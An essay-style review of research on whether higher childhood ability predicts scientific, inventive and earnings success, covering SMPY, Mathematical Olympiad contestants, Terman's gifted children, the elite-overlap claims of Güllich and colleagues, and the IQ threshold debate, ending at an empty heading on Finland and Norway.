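*Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences* (Park et al., 2007) uses two measures based on each person's maths and verbal scores. Level is the sum of the two scores, and tilt is maths minus verbal. Two children who each total 1,100 have the same level, but their tilts are opposite if one scored 700 in maths and 400 in verbal and the other scored the reverse. The paper reports that level contributed to creative achievement, while tilt was related to the kind of achievement. People who leaned towards maths accomplished more in science and technology, and people who leaned towards verbal ability accomplished more in the humanities.

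The same is true within the top 1 in 10,000. Lubinski and colleagues grouped the 320 participants by whether their maths and verbal scores differed by more than one standard deviation. The table shows their scores at age 12 and what they had done by about age 23.

| | Stronger in maths | Balanced | Stronger in verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 185 | 62 | 73 |
| Average SAT maths | 729 | 719 | 556 |
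| Average SAT verbal | 473 | 632 | 660 |
| First degree in maths, engineering, computing or physical science | 69% | 58% | 29% |
| First degree in humanities or arts | 8% | 23% | 42% |
| Notable achievements in science and technology | 16 of 21 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 20 |

Even children who leaned towards verbal ability averaged 556 in maths, their weaker subject, which was above the cut-off for the top 1 in 200. They could have coped with a physics degree, and 29 per cent did take a first degree in a mathematical or technical field. Most of the rest seem to have chosen what they were best at, as Makel and colleagues also found at Duke.

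The tilt between mathematical and verbal ability may also affect who patents. Among the 199 men in the third cohort who qualified on maths, 20 per cent had a patent by about age 34. The rate for the other 87 men, who must have qualified on verbal ability alone, works out at 13 per cent. This fits the idea that mathematical ability matters more than verbal ability for invention, but with only 11 inventors among the 87, the gap could be due to chance. The numbers for women are smaller still, with the published rate of 9.1 per cent for those who qualified on maths representing two inventors out of 22.

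Neither of these scores measures spatial ability, the skill of picturing objects and moving them around in the mind. Lubinski and Benbow regret that SMPY didn't test it consistently from the start, but in the late 1970s, 563 participants also took spatial tests designed for high school seniors. The researchers followed them up at ages 18, 23, 33 and 48. By 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication, and the researchers put each of the 160 into one category.

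| Category | People |
|---|---|
| Publication in arts, humanities, law or social science | 27 |
| Publication in biology or medicine | 35 |
| Publication in another scientific or technical field | 65 |
| Patent without a publication | 33 |

The researchers tested how well scores at 13 predicted a person's category. Maths and verbal scores together accounted for between 10 and 11 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much the groups differ on the scores relative to how much individuals vary overall. The spatial score added about 7.5 per cent, a statistically significant increase that brought the total to about 18 per cent. People who only had patents tended to have higher spatial scores than verbal scores. Those who published in the humanities or social sciences showed the reverse, and those who published in science and engineering had high scores on all three.

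The 18 per cent figure is based only on the 160 people who had achieved something, and it concerns which category they fell into. It doesn't show that a child with better spatial ability is more likely to invent anything. More than 80 per cent of the variance is also unexplained, which leaves room for interests, opportunity and chance. The categories are rough too, because 32 of the people in the publication groups also had patents. Still, it's impressive that a short test at 13 can help predict what kind of work someone will be doing at 48.

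The main Finnish results are based on scores for visuospatial ability, which SMPY mostly left out, so there is no reason to expect the two sets of estimates to match.

### Extra teaching, volunteers and changing times

The main difficulty in interpreting SMPY is that a child's score affected the child's education. Modern talent searches invite children who reach the average score for college-bound high school seniors to residential summer schools, where they typically complete a full high school course in three weeks. In the third cohort, 95 per cent used some form of acceleration, or studying material earlier than usual. About half skipped a grade, and 57 per cent took college courses while still at school. Lubinski and colleagues acknowledged in 2001 that a control group without those opportunities might not have done as well.

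Lubinski and Benbow conclude in their 2021 review that enough special teaching raises the chance of an outstanding career. If they are right, some of the gap between high and low scorers within the top 1 per cent could come from teaching that only the higher scorers received. The effects of ability and teaching are hard to separate, because abler children also learn faster from the same teaching. Lubinski and Benbow say that children who scored 700 at age 12 could cover at least twice as much in a three-week course as those who scored 500. They also argue that when every child can learn at their own pace, those who start ahead usually gain more. To find out how much the teaching adds, researchers would need to offer it to a random half of a group of equally able children and follow both halves for decades.

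The participants are also volunteers. More than 80 per cent of those surveyed at about 33 replied, which is high for such a long study, but successful people may be more willing to answer. That can't explain the main result, because even if nobody missing from the third cohort's survey had a patent, the rate would still be 55 in 501, or 11 per cent. A larger worry is the children who never took the test. Critics told Nature (2016) that talent searches overlook able pupils, especially in poor and rural districts. Dona Matthews, a developmental psychologist, said that the focus on predicting who will succeed could sell those children short. Among American children with the same scores, invention rates vary greatly with family income, so SMPY's results probably reflect what able children do when their families and schools help them.

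What a score predicts has also changed over time. Lubinski and colleagues list doctorate rates for three American studies of children in the top 1 per cent. About 27 per cent of men earned a doctorate in the study the psychologist Lewis Terman launched in 1920, 30 per cent in a national study from 1960, and 28 per cent in SMPY's cohorts from the 1970s. For women the rates were 4, 5 and 24 per cent. Ability was similar in all three studies, so the sixfold rise for women must have come mostly from changes in what women could do and were encouraged to do. Results from American children of the 1970s and 1980s may therefore not apply to other countries or generations.

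Lubinski and Benbow's main reply to sceptics is that studies finding no benefit from further ability fail at least one of four requirements: a test with a high enough ceiling, a large sample, outcomes that are rare or hard to reach, and enough time for people to do notable work. SMPY meets these requirements better than most earlier studies. Their argument explains why a poor study could miss a real effect, but it doesn't address the effect of extra teaching. Lubinski and Benbow don't claim that ability is sufficient, and Makel and colleagues conclude that notable achievement depends on ability, commitment and opportunity.

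Recent SMPY work is mostly about other questions. SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists five papers under a heading that describes the claim of an ability threshold as "falsified", and the newest of them is from 2010. Later papers follow up the graduate students after 25 years, examine whether skipping ahead at school harmed participants' wellbeing, and describe their lives at 50. None of the titles since 2020 mentions a new comparison of quarters of the top 1 per cent, so the 2021 review rests on the older data.

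Most SMPY results also record only whether someone has any patent or paper, which may understate what the highest scorers produce. One Duke participant held 43 patents but counts the same in the patent rate as someone with one. Vanderbilt University reports 817 patents for the 2,409 people in the 2007 study, about 340 per 1,000 people, but that total doesn't show how the patents were spread across the quarters. If a few prolific inventors hold most of them, even a count by quarter would depend heavily on which quarters those few people were in.

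## Do the most gifted children become the leading scientists?

The SMPY researchers started with gifted children and recorded what they achieved as adults. Other researchers start with eminent adults and look back at their early years. Findings from the two approaches can both be true even when they seem to contradict each other. Most gifted children never become leading scientists, and most leading scientists may not have been exceptional children, but gifted children could still be much more likely than others to become leading scientists.

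### Two different probabilities

In a hypothetical population of a million children, 10,000 are in the top 1 per cent for measured ability. If 1 in 10,000 of the other 990,000 becomes an eminent scientist, and children in the top 1 per cent are 20 times as likely to do so, the top 1 per cent produces 20 eminent scientists and everyone else produces 99. A search limited to the top 1 per cent would therefore miss about five out of six future eminent scientists, and 998 in every 1,000 children it selected would never become eminent scientists.

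To learn how much achievement rises with measured ability, we need to compare the chance that a gifted child becomes eminent with the chance for other children. The chance that an eminent adult was a gifted child also depends on how many gifted children there are, and children outside the top 1 per cent outnumber those in it by 99 to 1. The table shows how large the gifted group's advantage has to be before the group produces a large share of eminent adults.

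| How many times likelier the top 1 per cent are to become eminent | Share of eminent people who come from the top 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| 1 (no advantage) | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 50 | 34% |
| 99 | 50% |

According to Infoproc (2019), a science blog, about 10 per cent of 677 highly gifted children had reached eminence 35 years later, in positions such as full professor at a research university or senior executive. The blogger guessed that about 1 in 1,000 people in the general population gets that far, which would make the gifted children's success rate 100 times the average. That guess must be too low, because if 10 per cent of the top 1 per cent become eminent, they alone make up 1 in 1,000 of the population, and nobody else could be eminent. If the true rate were 5 in 1,000, for instance, the gifted would be about 25 times as likely to succeed as other people and would make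 up a fifth of the eminent.

### What olympiad scores predict

The International Mathematical Olympiad allows the same comparison among teenagers who would nearly all get top scores on an ordinary test. Agarwal and Gaule took the names and scores of 4,710 contestants from the contest's official website, using the last appearance of anyone who had competed more than once. They looked for each person in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer database of more than 200,000 mathematicians and their doctorates, and counted papers and citations up to 2015. They also searched online for the current jobs of the 2,272 contestants who had won a medal. The latest contestants competed in 2000, so they had 15 years of follow-up, long enough for most people to finish a doctorate.

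The average contestant scored 16 points out of 42, with a standard deviation (SD) of 11. Each extra point was associated with a higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate (by 1 percentage point), being invited to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians (by 0.1 percentage points) and winning a Fields Medal (by 0.03 percentage points). A contestant one SD above the average was therefore about 11 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate, a large difference given that 22 per cent of all contestants earned one.

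Those figures come from fitting straight lines, but a straight line can't be right for the Fields Medal. About 0.2 per cent of contestants won one. If the chance fell by 0.03 percentage points for each point lower a contestant scored, it would reach zero at a score of about 10 and be negative below that. The real chance must be close to zero over much of the scale and rise mainly near the top.

The percentage gains in papers and citations are also less exact than they appear. Many contestants never published any mathematics, and zero has no logarithm, so Agarwal and Gaule added one to each contestant's count before taking logarithms. This treats going from no papers to one as the same gain as going from 9 to 19.

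Two of the six problems are normally much harder than the rest, and points on those two are better predictors. In a 2018 working paper version of the study, Agarwal and Gaule report that each point on a hard problem was associated with a 1.3 percentage point rise in the chance of a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for a point on an easier one. Among the roughly 1,000 contestants who earned mathematics doctorates, each extra point was associated with about 2 per cent more papers and 4 per cent more citations. Higher scorers also published more and were cited more than lower scorers who took their doctorates at the same university.

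A high score might help a career for reasons other than ability. A gold medal looks good on a university application, and it may persuade a teenager to choose mathematics over medicine. Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing contestants who had just reached the score for a better medal with those who had just missed it. The two groups should be almost equally able, so any jump in later success would probably come from the medal itself. The better medal was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point rise in the chance of a doctorate, with a 95 per cent interval from about −3.5 to +6.3, so there was no clear effect, though there could still be a small one. The test also can't detect any benefit of being on a national team, since every contestant was on one.

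Scores also predicted careers within medal groups. Among the 371 gold medallists, each extra point was associated with a 3.6 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, compared with 1.0 among the 1,126 bronze medallists. Among the 775 silver medallists, the difference was only 0.2, indistinguishable from zero, although those with higher scores tended to have more papers and citations. The uneven pattern suggests that the estimates for these smaller groups are rather noisy, but there is no sign that the link disappears among the best contestants.

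Agarwal and Gaule also found that, among people with mathematics doctorates, gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten highest-ranked departments. Judging by the working paper's figures, about five of the 145 gold medallists won, so one winner more or fewer would change the ratio by about ten. Still, graduates of those departments are themselves very able, and a gap this large is hard to attribute to luck.

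A Fields Medal winner is far more likely to have been an olympiad medallist than an olympiad medallist is to win a Fields Medal. Of the 26 Fields Medals awarded between 1994 and 2018, 14 went to former olympiad medallists, 12 of whom had won gold. Only about 0.4 per cent of the 2,272 olympiad medallists in Agarwal and Gaule's data had gone on to win a Fields Medal.

Olympiad scores alone account for only about 8 per cent of the differences between contestants in doctorates, papers and citations. Strong researchers also do not always do well on contest problems. Agarwal and Gaule retell a story about the last problem of the 1988 olympiad, which the organisers thought might be too hard to set. Four of Australia's leading number theorists each failed to solve it in six hours, but eleven teenagers solved it perfectly at the contest.

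### Equal scores, poorer countries

Contestants from poorer countries went on to do much less mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Agarwal and Gaule grouped countries by the World Bank's income bands for 2000. About 26 per cent of contestants from high-income countries earned mathematics doctorates. At equal scores, the rate was lower by about 4 percentage points for contestants from upper-middle-income countries, 10 for those from lower-middle-income countries and 15 for those from low-income countries. Coming from a low-income country reduced the chance of a doctorate by about as much as scoring 14 or 15 fewer points in the contest.

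Agarwal and Gaule also report that contestants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer papers and received 56 per cent fewer citations. They seem to have taken these percentages directly from log differences of 0.337 and 0.560, an approximation that is accurate only for small differences. The proper conversion gives about 29 and 43 per cent, which are still large gaps.

The same pattern could appear if contestants from poorer countries were weaker mathematicians who had trained harder for the contest. The evidence is mostly against this. Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to have competed more than once, so by that measure they had less practice. They also scored about 3 points higher on average than contestants from rich countries, perhaps because many poor countries send no team.

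The 2018 working paper finds that most of the gap arises at the doctorate. Contestants from low-income countries were as likely as others to take a doctorate abroad, but 15 percentage points less likely to take one at home, where universities often had little mathematical research. Among those who earned a doctorate, the differences in output between rich and poor countries were smaller and mostly too uncertain to establish. The gap in doctorates widened with contest score, from roughly 9 percentage points for someone who scored zero to 18 for someone who scored 30. Medallists from low-income countries did not turn up in other visible careers instead. They were no more likely than other medallists to hold academic posts in other subjects, and about 9 percentage points more likely to have no online profile that the researchers could find.

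Chetty and colleagues found a much larger gap between rich and poor American children. But a teenager who reaches the olympiad has already had good teaching and some luck, so Agarwal and Gaule regard their estimate as a lower bound. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's people but won 64 per cent of the gold medals in the data. Some children in poorer countries who could have won medals probably never heard of the contest.

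### Terman and the two physicists he rejected

In the 1920s Lewis Terman of Stanford University tested Californian schoolchildren and chose 1,528 with very high IQs to follow through life. Many people then believed that child prodigies ended up obscure and sickly. Terman reported after 30 years that most of the children he followed had become healthy, well-adjusted and successful adults (*The Fate of Child Prodigies*, The Saturday Evening Post, 2016). He wanted schools to test every American child's IQ so they could find and train the country's future leaders.

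Luis Alvarez and William Shockley took Terman's test as boys and scored too low to join his study, but both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. None of the children he selected won a Nobel Prize. Nautilus, a science magazine, presents this as a failure of IQ testing. It also reports that the most successful men in Terman's group had much the same IQs as the least successful, but all these men had scored within a narrow range at the top, so we would expect a weak correlation between IQ and success.

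Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) reply in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists* that the prize was too rare and Terman's cut-off too strict. A rough calculation supports the first point. Suppose that 1 in 500,000 Americans of that generation won a Nobel Prize in science, which is probably generous, and that every winner had been in the top 1 per cent as a child. A gifted child's chance of winning would then be 1 in 5,000, and a group of 1,528 would contain 0.3 winners on average. Terman would have had no winners about three times in four, even though the example assumes that only children in the top 1 per cent could win. The absence of laureates is therefore almost no evidence on whether high IQ matters.

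The two rejected boys are harder to explain. At odds of 1 in 500,000, a group of 10,000 ordinary children would have only about a 2 per cent chance of producing even one laureate. But teachers had nominated many of the children Terman's team tested, so those he rejected were not ordinary either, and some must have missed the cut-off narrowly. A child's score also varies from day to day, so a strict cut-off on a single test will always exclude some children who would have passed on another day. There are usually more children just below a high cut-off than above it.

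The test may also have measured the wrong thing. Lubinski (2016), a review of a century of research on gifted children, quotes Terman's 1954 admission that such tests could not predict "what direction the achievement will take". Terman thought interests and special aptitudes decided whether a gifted child became a scientist or a poet. If Alvarez and Shockley were much stronger in mathematical or spatial reasoning than in other areas, a single IQ score would have understated their ability in physics.

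Terman's reputation has suffered for other reasons, including his support for eugenics. Warne (2018) describes an anonymous reviewer who doubted that anyone should still analyse the data because racist attitudes lay behind the study. Warne thinks that critics have oversimplified Terman's views. Terman's motives don't change what his subjects did in their later careers, but his beliefs may have influenced which children his team tested.

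### Are early and adult stars different people?

Güllich, Barth and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Science, 2025). They reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 leading adult athletes, scientists, musicians and chess players, and concluded that top young performers and top adults are largely different people. In several fields, they estimated that nearly 90 per cent of the people in the two groups were different.

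To get this figure they divided the number of people who were in both the early and the adult elite by the number who were in either. If P is the share of early stars who become adult stars, and R is the share of adult stars who had been early stars, their formula reduces to

overlap = 1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1)

Among athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 18 per cent did so again as adults, and 28 per cent of adult internationals had competed internationally as juniors. About 12 per cent of all athletes who competed internationally at either level therefore did so at both.

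The overlap combines the two probabilities into one number, so it is a poor guide to either. It also depends on the sizes of the groups. Güllich and colleagues report that children in the top 1 per cent for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5 per cent for earnings are 99 per cent different people. A group of 1 per cent can't make up more than a fifth of a group of 5 per cent, so they would still be 80 per cent different if every gifted child became a top earner. If ability had no link with earnings, they would be a little over 99 per cent different. Taken at face value, the reported figure means that gifted children were less than twice as likely as average to be top earners in their mid-thirties. That would be a weak link, but it concerns salaries at an age when many scientists are still on junior pay.

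Two groups can also be strongly linked even if most of their members belong to only one of them. In Britain, nearly 90 per cent of the people who were either in the top 6.7 per cent at school or among the roughly 5 per cent of the population who graduated from a leading university were in only one of those groups. This implies that about 16 per cent of the top pupils graduated from a leading university, compared with about 4 per cent of everyone else.

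Güllich and colleagues accept that early success improves the odds. They report that, in countries with full records, athletes who had reached international junior championships were 49 times as likely as others to reach senior ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of young athletes reach the junior championships. If the figure were 0.8 per cent, a 49-fold advantage would mean that they made up 28 per cent of senior internationals, which is the share Güllich and colleagues report. The "nearly 90 per cent" finding therefore does not contradict the olympiad results or SMPY's.

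### Do the best start out behind the second best?

Güllich and colleagues also claim that among the very best adults, those who peaked highest had been worse than their rivals when young. This would be a real challenge to the idea that more early ability is always better. Their evidence on scientists comes from three main comparisons:

- 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry, compared with 1,595 people whom others had nominated but who never won. The laureates' work had less citation impact early on.
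- 45 German laureates, compared with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students and took longer to become full professors.
- 510 science laureates, compared with 2,900 members and prize winners of the Royal Society and the American National Academy of Sciences. The laureates had more often worked or had serious hobbies outside science.

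None of these datasets includes a test of ability. "Early performance" means citations, scholarships and promotions in early adulthood, which depend on choice of topic, supervisors and fashion as well as on talent. A scientist who spends ten years on a hard problem may look slow by these measures and then win a Nobel Prize for solving it. The finding could therefore be correct without being evidence of whether the laureates had been cleverer or less clever children than the nominees.

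Michel Nivard has criticised the claim on statistical grounds. He accepts that early and adult performance are negatively related among the elite, but argues that "conditioning on elite status reverses the association" (quoted by the Danish blog Punditokraterne in *Selektions bias*, 2025). On his argument, the negative link appears because the analysis includes only people who reached the elite.

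In an invented example, 20 of 100 young scientists do strong early work. Half of those 20 later do outstanding work, as do 10 of the other 80, so outstanding work is four times as likely after a strong start. A prize committee then shortlists everyone who did outstanding work, along with all the strong starters, because their names are already familiar. On this shortlist, 10 of the 20 strong starters did outstanding work, but so did all 10 of the slow starters, who could not have reached it otherwise. Anyone who studied only the shortlist would conclude that strong starters are less likely to do outstanding work.

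Güllich and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. They reply that studying a narrow band of performers could weaken a positive link but not make it negative. That is usually right when the elite are chosen purely for their adult performance, but it fails when early success itself helps people into the elite, as in the example. This probably affects some of their comparisons more than others. The comparisons of scientists look vulnerable, because early fame could well help a scientist get a Nobel nomination, and an early professorship could help with a national award.

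The chess comparison looks less vulnerable, because a player's rank depends on results. At age 14, the world's top three players of the past decade were rated 62 points below those who ranked fourth to tenth, but at their peak they were rated 48 points above them. This compares 15 players with 9, however, so a few unusual careers could have produced it. The pattern among athletes is the hardest to explain in Nivard's way, because the researchers sorted more than 900 of them by adult results. But such a pattern can have other causes in sport. Teenagers who mature early are bigger and stronger at 14, and they lose that advantage once everyone has finished growing.

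Güllich and colleagues propose three explanations for why the best adults seem to start slowly and try more things. The first is that people who sample several disciplines are more likely to find the one that suits them best. The second is that varied experience makes people better learners, because they meet more kinds of problem and find out which ways of studying work for them. The third is that early specialists are at greater risk of injury, burnout or getting stuck in something they no longer enjoy. All three are plausible, and more than one may be true, but Güllich and colleagues proposed them after seeing the data and offer them only as a starting point for research. In science, a simpler possibility is that very able people have time for a second subject or a serious hobby because their main work comes easily, in which case breadth would be a sign of ability and not a cause of success.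 Biographers have also written more about laureates than about other scientists, so laureates' hobbies are more likely to be on record.

Güllich and colleagues conclude that elite programmes shouldn't select children for top early performance, but this doesn't follow from the overlap figures. Although most future stars are outside the early elite, a programme with 100 places has to choose particular children, and by the paper's figures a junior international is 49 times as likely to succeed as another young athlete. The overlap figures do give a reason not to shut out late starters, since a system that admitted no one after age 14 would miss most of its eventual champions.

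## Is there a level above which more ability stops helping?

The threshold claim is that more ability stops helping above some level, usually put at an IQ of about 120, which about 1 person in 11 exceeds. On this view, an IQ of 100 may hold a would-be scientist back, but a mathematician with an IQ of 150 has no advantage over a colleague with 120. If this were true, an elite programme could choose among applicants above that level on grounds other than ability.

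For most of the outcomes researchers have studied, there is no level above which more ability stops helping. But ability scores predict surprisingly little about which working scientists do best.

### Where the claim came from

Psychologists usually trace the claim to the American psychologist J. P. Guilford, who suggested in 1967 that intelligence limits how well people do on creativity tests only up to a point. Such a test might ask people to think of as many uses as they can for a brick.

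*Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (2021), a review of research on how scientists develop, finds little support for a threshold above which more ability stops helping. Several of the studies that favoured a threshold were small, larger ones mostly found none, and those that did find one put it at different levels. Guilford himself looked for the effect and could not find it. Across all levels of ability, intelligence and creativity scores correlate at about 0.25, or about 0.4 after correction for measurement error.

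Tests of how many ideas people can generate, such as uses for a brick, don't settle much about invention, because someone can do well on them and never discover anything. Intelligence correlates less with the creative achievements people report than with scores on these tests, at 0.16 overall and 0.19 for science. Those figures come mainly from one questionnaire.

The claim now has other versions. Some psychologists think very high ability hinders creativity. Others have found a threshold only among people who are not very open to new experiences. A more cautious version is that ability is necessary but not sufficient. On this view, people with below-average reasoning scores in childhood seldom achieve much creatively, while high scorers may or may not.

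### Scientists' IQs and their citations

The best evidence for a threshold comes from studies of scientists. In 1966 the sociologists Bayer and Folger compared American biochemists' IQs with how often other scientists had cited them, and found a correlation close to zero. Jonathan and Stephen Cole reported much the same in their 1973 book on inequality in science. If ability mattered for research at every level, we might expect the biochemists with the highest IQs to be cited at least somewhat more than the rest.

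People also often cite the psychologist Anne Roe's tests of 64 eminent American scientists, published in 1952, to support the threshold claim. The lowest verbal score was equivalent to an IQ of about 121, so an IQ of 120 seems to have been enough for at least one of them. But the median was about 166 on the verbal test, 154 on the mathematical one and 137 on the spatial one. On a normal curve, only about 1 in 70 of the people above IQ 120 is also above 145. Even if Roe's rough conversion to IQ made the verbal scores 20 points too high, half of her scientists scored above 145. Universities favour high scorers, which must account for part of the excess, but her results still fit the threshold claim badly.

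Moneta-Koehler and colleagues (2017) followed 683 doctoral students in biomedicine at Vanderbilt University and found that scores on the GRE, an admission test for graduate school, did not predict how many papers they published as first author. An older analysis by Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones (2001), which pooled many studies, found a small positive correlation between scores and research output. Some universities have taken results like Vanderbilt's as a reason to drop the test. Defenders of the test reply that such studies include only admitted students, and the same objection applies to the studies of biochemists.

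### Why correlations shrink among similar people

When everyone in a study has similar ability, range restriction weakens the correlation according to a formula:

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

Here R is the correlation between score and output in the whole population, r is the same correlation in the selected group, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the group divided by the standard deviation in the population.

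The formula comes from splitting the variance of output into two parts, with score and output both measured in SDs. A person's output is R times their score, plus the combined effect of everything else, such as drive, training and luck. In the whole population, the score contributes R² to the variance of output and everything else contributes 1 − R². In the selected group, the variance of scores falls from 1 to u², so the score contributes only u²R², while everything else still contributes 1 − R². The correlation in that group is the square root of the score's share of the total variance of output.

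Suppose ability scores and output correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, and scores in a group spread 0.4 times as widely as in the population. If the population variance of output is set to 1, scores contribute 0.04 to the variance within the group and everything else contributes 0.75. The score's share of the variance falls from 25 per cent to 5 per cent, and the correlation from 0.5 to 0.225. But an extra population SD of ability still adds half a population SD of output, as it does in the whole population. The correlation is lower only because few people in the group differ in ability by that much.

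On a normal curve, IQs above 120 have a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. Because of this narrower range, a population correlation of 0.5 between IQ and inventive output would fall to 0.225 among people above 120, even if there were no threshold there. A population correlation of 0.3 would fall to 0.125, which a study of 200 scientists would fail to detect more often than not. IQ scores also contain a random error of a few points, which matters little across the whole population but is large relative to a standard deviation of 6.

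However, range restriction doesn't refute the threshold claim. The correction formula assumes that the same straight-line relationship continues above IQ 120, which supporters of the claim deny. We would expect a weak correlation among scientists with similar scores whether or not ability stops helping, so we can't use the studies of biochemists to decide which is true.

### Two other ways to get a false plateau

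A low test ceiling has a similar effect. Suppose the top mark on a test corresponds to an IQ of 130. Everyone above that level gets the top mark, and only about 6 in 100 of them are above 145. Even if that small group produces far more than the rest, the average output of people with the top mark will mostly reflect people just above 130. Near the ceiling, one careless mistake may also be the only difference between 39 and 40 correct answers out of 40, so the last few marks can appear to bring no benefit.

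Some tests have been too easy to measure differences among the most able people. Roe did not give her mathematical test to the physicists because it was too easy for them. In SMPY's third cohort, most of those who reported a quantitative GRE score had the maximum.

Selecting people for other strengths can flatten the curve relating ability to output, even when the test measures ability perfectly. Suppose that ability and drive each score 1, 2 or 3 points, that all nine combinations are equally common, and that a scientist's output is the sum of the two scores. Across everyone, average output is 3 at the lowest level of ability, 4 at the middle and 5 at the highest.

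Suppose a person's output is the sum of their ability and drive, each scored from 1 to 3, and every combination is equally common. A university rejects anyone whose total is below 4, and people with a total of 6 go to a more famous university. Among the students who remain, average output is 4 at the lowest level of ability and 4.5 at both the middle and highest levels. Someone who studied only this university would find that ability stops helping after the middle level, although each extra point of ability still adds a full point to a person's output. The plateau appears because the low-ability students who got in all had the most drive, and the people with the most ability and drive went elsewhere. Nivard's objection to the claim that the best adults start slowly relies on the same effect.

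Admissions committees look at grades, references and laboratory experience as well as test scores, so an admitted student with a low GRE score was probably strong in something else. The Vanderbilt result therefore can't show how students would do if the university ignored scores, because it would then admit different students.

### Following whole generations

Studies of entire generations avoid most of these problems because nobody has selected the people in them. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) used four long-running surveys of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, the earliest begun in 1957. They compared ability in youth with later outcomes in work, education, health and social life, and looked for a level above which higher scores stopped helping or did harm.

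They found neither. Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or had almost no link to it. They measured each link with R², the proportion of the differences between people that scores account for. With a straight line, R² ranged from 0.002 to 0.256. Allowing the line to bend raised it by only 0.001 on average. The larger bends they found mostly failed to reappear in other surveys or in later waves of the same one.

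The figure of 0.001 is weaker evidence against a plateau than it looks. Suppose an outcome improves in a straight line up to an IQ of 120 and then stops improving. Because few people are far above 120, a single straight line would still explain about 97 per cent of the variation that the true, bent curve explains. If ability explained 10 per cent of the variation in that outcome, ignoring the plateau would reduce R² by only about 0.003. An average of 0.001 leaves little room for a plateau in the outcomes most closely linked to ability, such as education, but a plateau in the weakly linked ones could easily go unnoticed. Brown and colleagues also looked for thresholds directly and found no evidence of one, which is more convincing.

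The paper does not seem to have included invention among its outcomes. The catalogue of the National Longitudinal Surveys, which supplied two of the four datasets, lists income, education, health, depression, wellbeing and sociability for the paper, but not patents or research. The surveys are also too small to show much about the extreme top. Among 48,558 people, the normal curve predicts about 66 with IQs above 145 and only one or two above 160. Wai had previously worked on SMPY with Lubinski and Benbow, so the paper shares an author with earlier work against the threshold claim, although the data are separate.

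Studies of job performance are consistent with these results. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, a paper on ability and personal finances, cites a meta-analysis in which only 5 to 6 per cent of studies found that the relationship between ability and performance was not a straight line. Chance alone would produce about that many if each study used the usual 1-in-20 standard of significance.

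### The plateau among Swedish earners

Recent evidence on the other side concerns pay. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, linked the scores of 59,000 Swedish conscripts to their later wages. Ability and wages were closely related over most of the wage range, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at about 1 SD above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, adds that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to differences in ability.

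According to Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, 670,203 men entered the labour market in the years covered. Keuschnigg and colleagues kept the 59,387 whose scores they had and whose wages they could follow for 11 years around the age of 40. Each percentile of earners contains about 590 men, enough to estimate their average ability to within about 0.08 standard deviations. Chance could explain the small dip at the very top, but not a plateau across the top tenth.

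Keuschnigg and colleagues sorted men by wage and calculated the average ability at each wage. Their result doesn't establish that being cleverer stops raising a man's pay, because that threshold claim is about the average wage at each level of ability. The two averages can behave quite differently, as this invented population of 10,000 men shows.

| Ability | Men | High wage | Very high wage |
|---|---|---|---|
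| Average | 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 40 (0.5%) |
| 1 SD above average | 1,800 | 270 (15%) | 54 (3%) |
| 2 SDs above average | 200 | 60 (30%) | 14 (7%) |
| Average ability of the men with this wage | | 0.80 SDs | 0.76 SDs |

As in Sweden, men with very high wages are slightly less able, on average, than men with merely high ones. But the chance of a very high wage keeps rising with ability, and a man 2 standard deviations above average in ability is 14 times as likely to have one as an average man. As with gifted children and eminent scientists, the most able men are too few to fill most of the best-paid jobs.

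This also makes the plateau's level less surprising. If wages and ability had a correlation of 0.4 and both followed normal curves, the top 1 per cent of earners would average about 1.1 SDs above the mean in ability, even without a threshold. But men at the 90th percentile for wages would average only about 0.5 SDs above it. We should therefore expect average ability to keep rising within the top tenth of earners, so the plateau in Sweden does need explaining.

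### Luck, family and the top of the pay scale

Keuschnigg and colleagues point to luck and family advantage as possible reasons why cognitive ability plateaus among top earners. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the underlying theory, which comes from two mathematical models by Denrell and Liu (2012).

In one of the models, each success makes the next one more likely, as when a good first job leads to a better second one. Very skilled people succeed most of the time, so an early lucky break adds little for them. Moderately skilled people gain more from a lucky break, and there are many more of them, so those who get one outnumber the very skilled among the most successful. Random variation has the same effect in the other model, where a long run of successes more often comes from a fairly skilled person with a lot of luck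 than from a rare, brilliant one.

The invented population above illustrates such a process. Among men who earn at least a high wage, roughly the same share reach a very high one at every level of ability. The share is 20 per cent for average men, 17 per cent for those at 1 SD and 19 per cent for those at 2 SDs. Ability strongly affects who gets into the well-paid group but not who rises to the top of it. The Swedish plateau is evidence of that kind of process, in which a man's pay at the very top is a poor guide to his ability. The registers don't record luck, though, so any estimate of how much luck or family connections contribute is an inference.

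### No plateau in Finland or Norway

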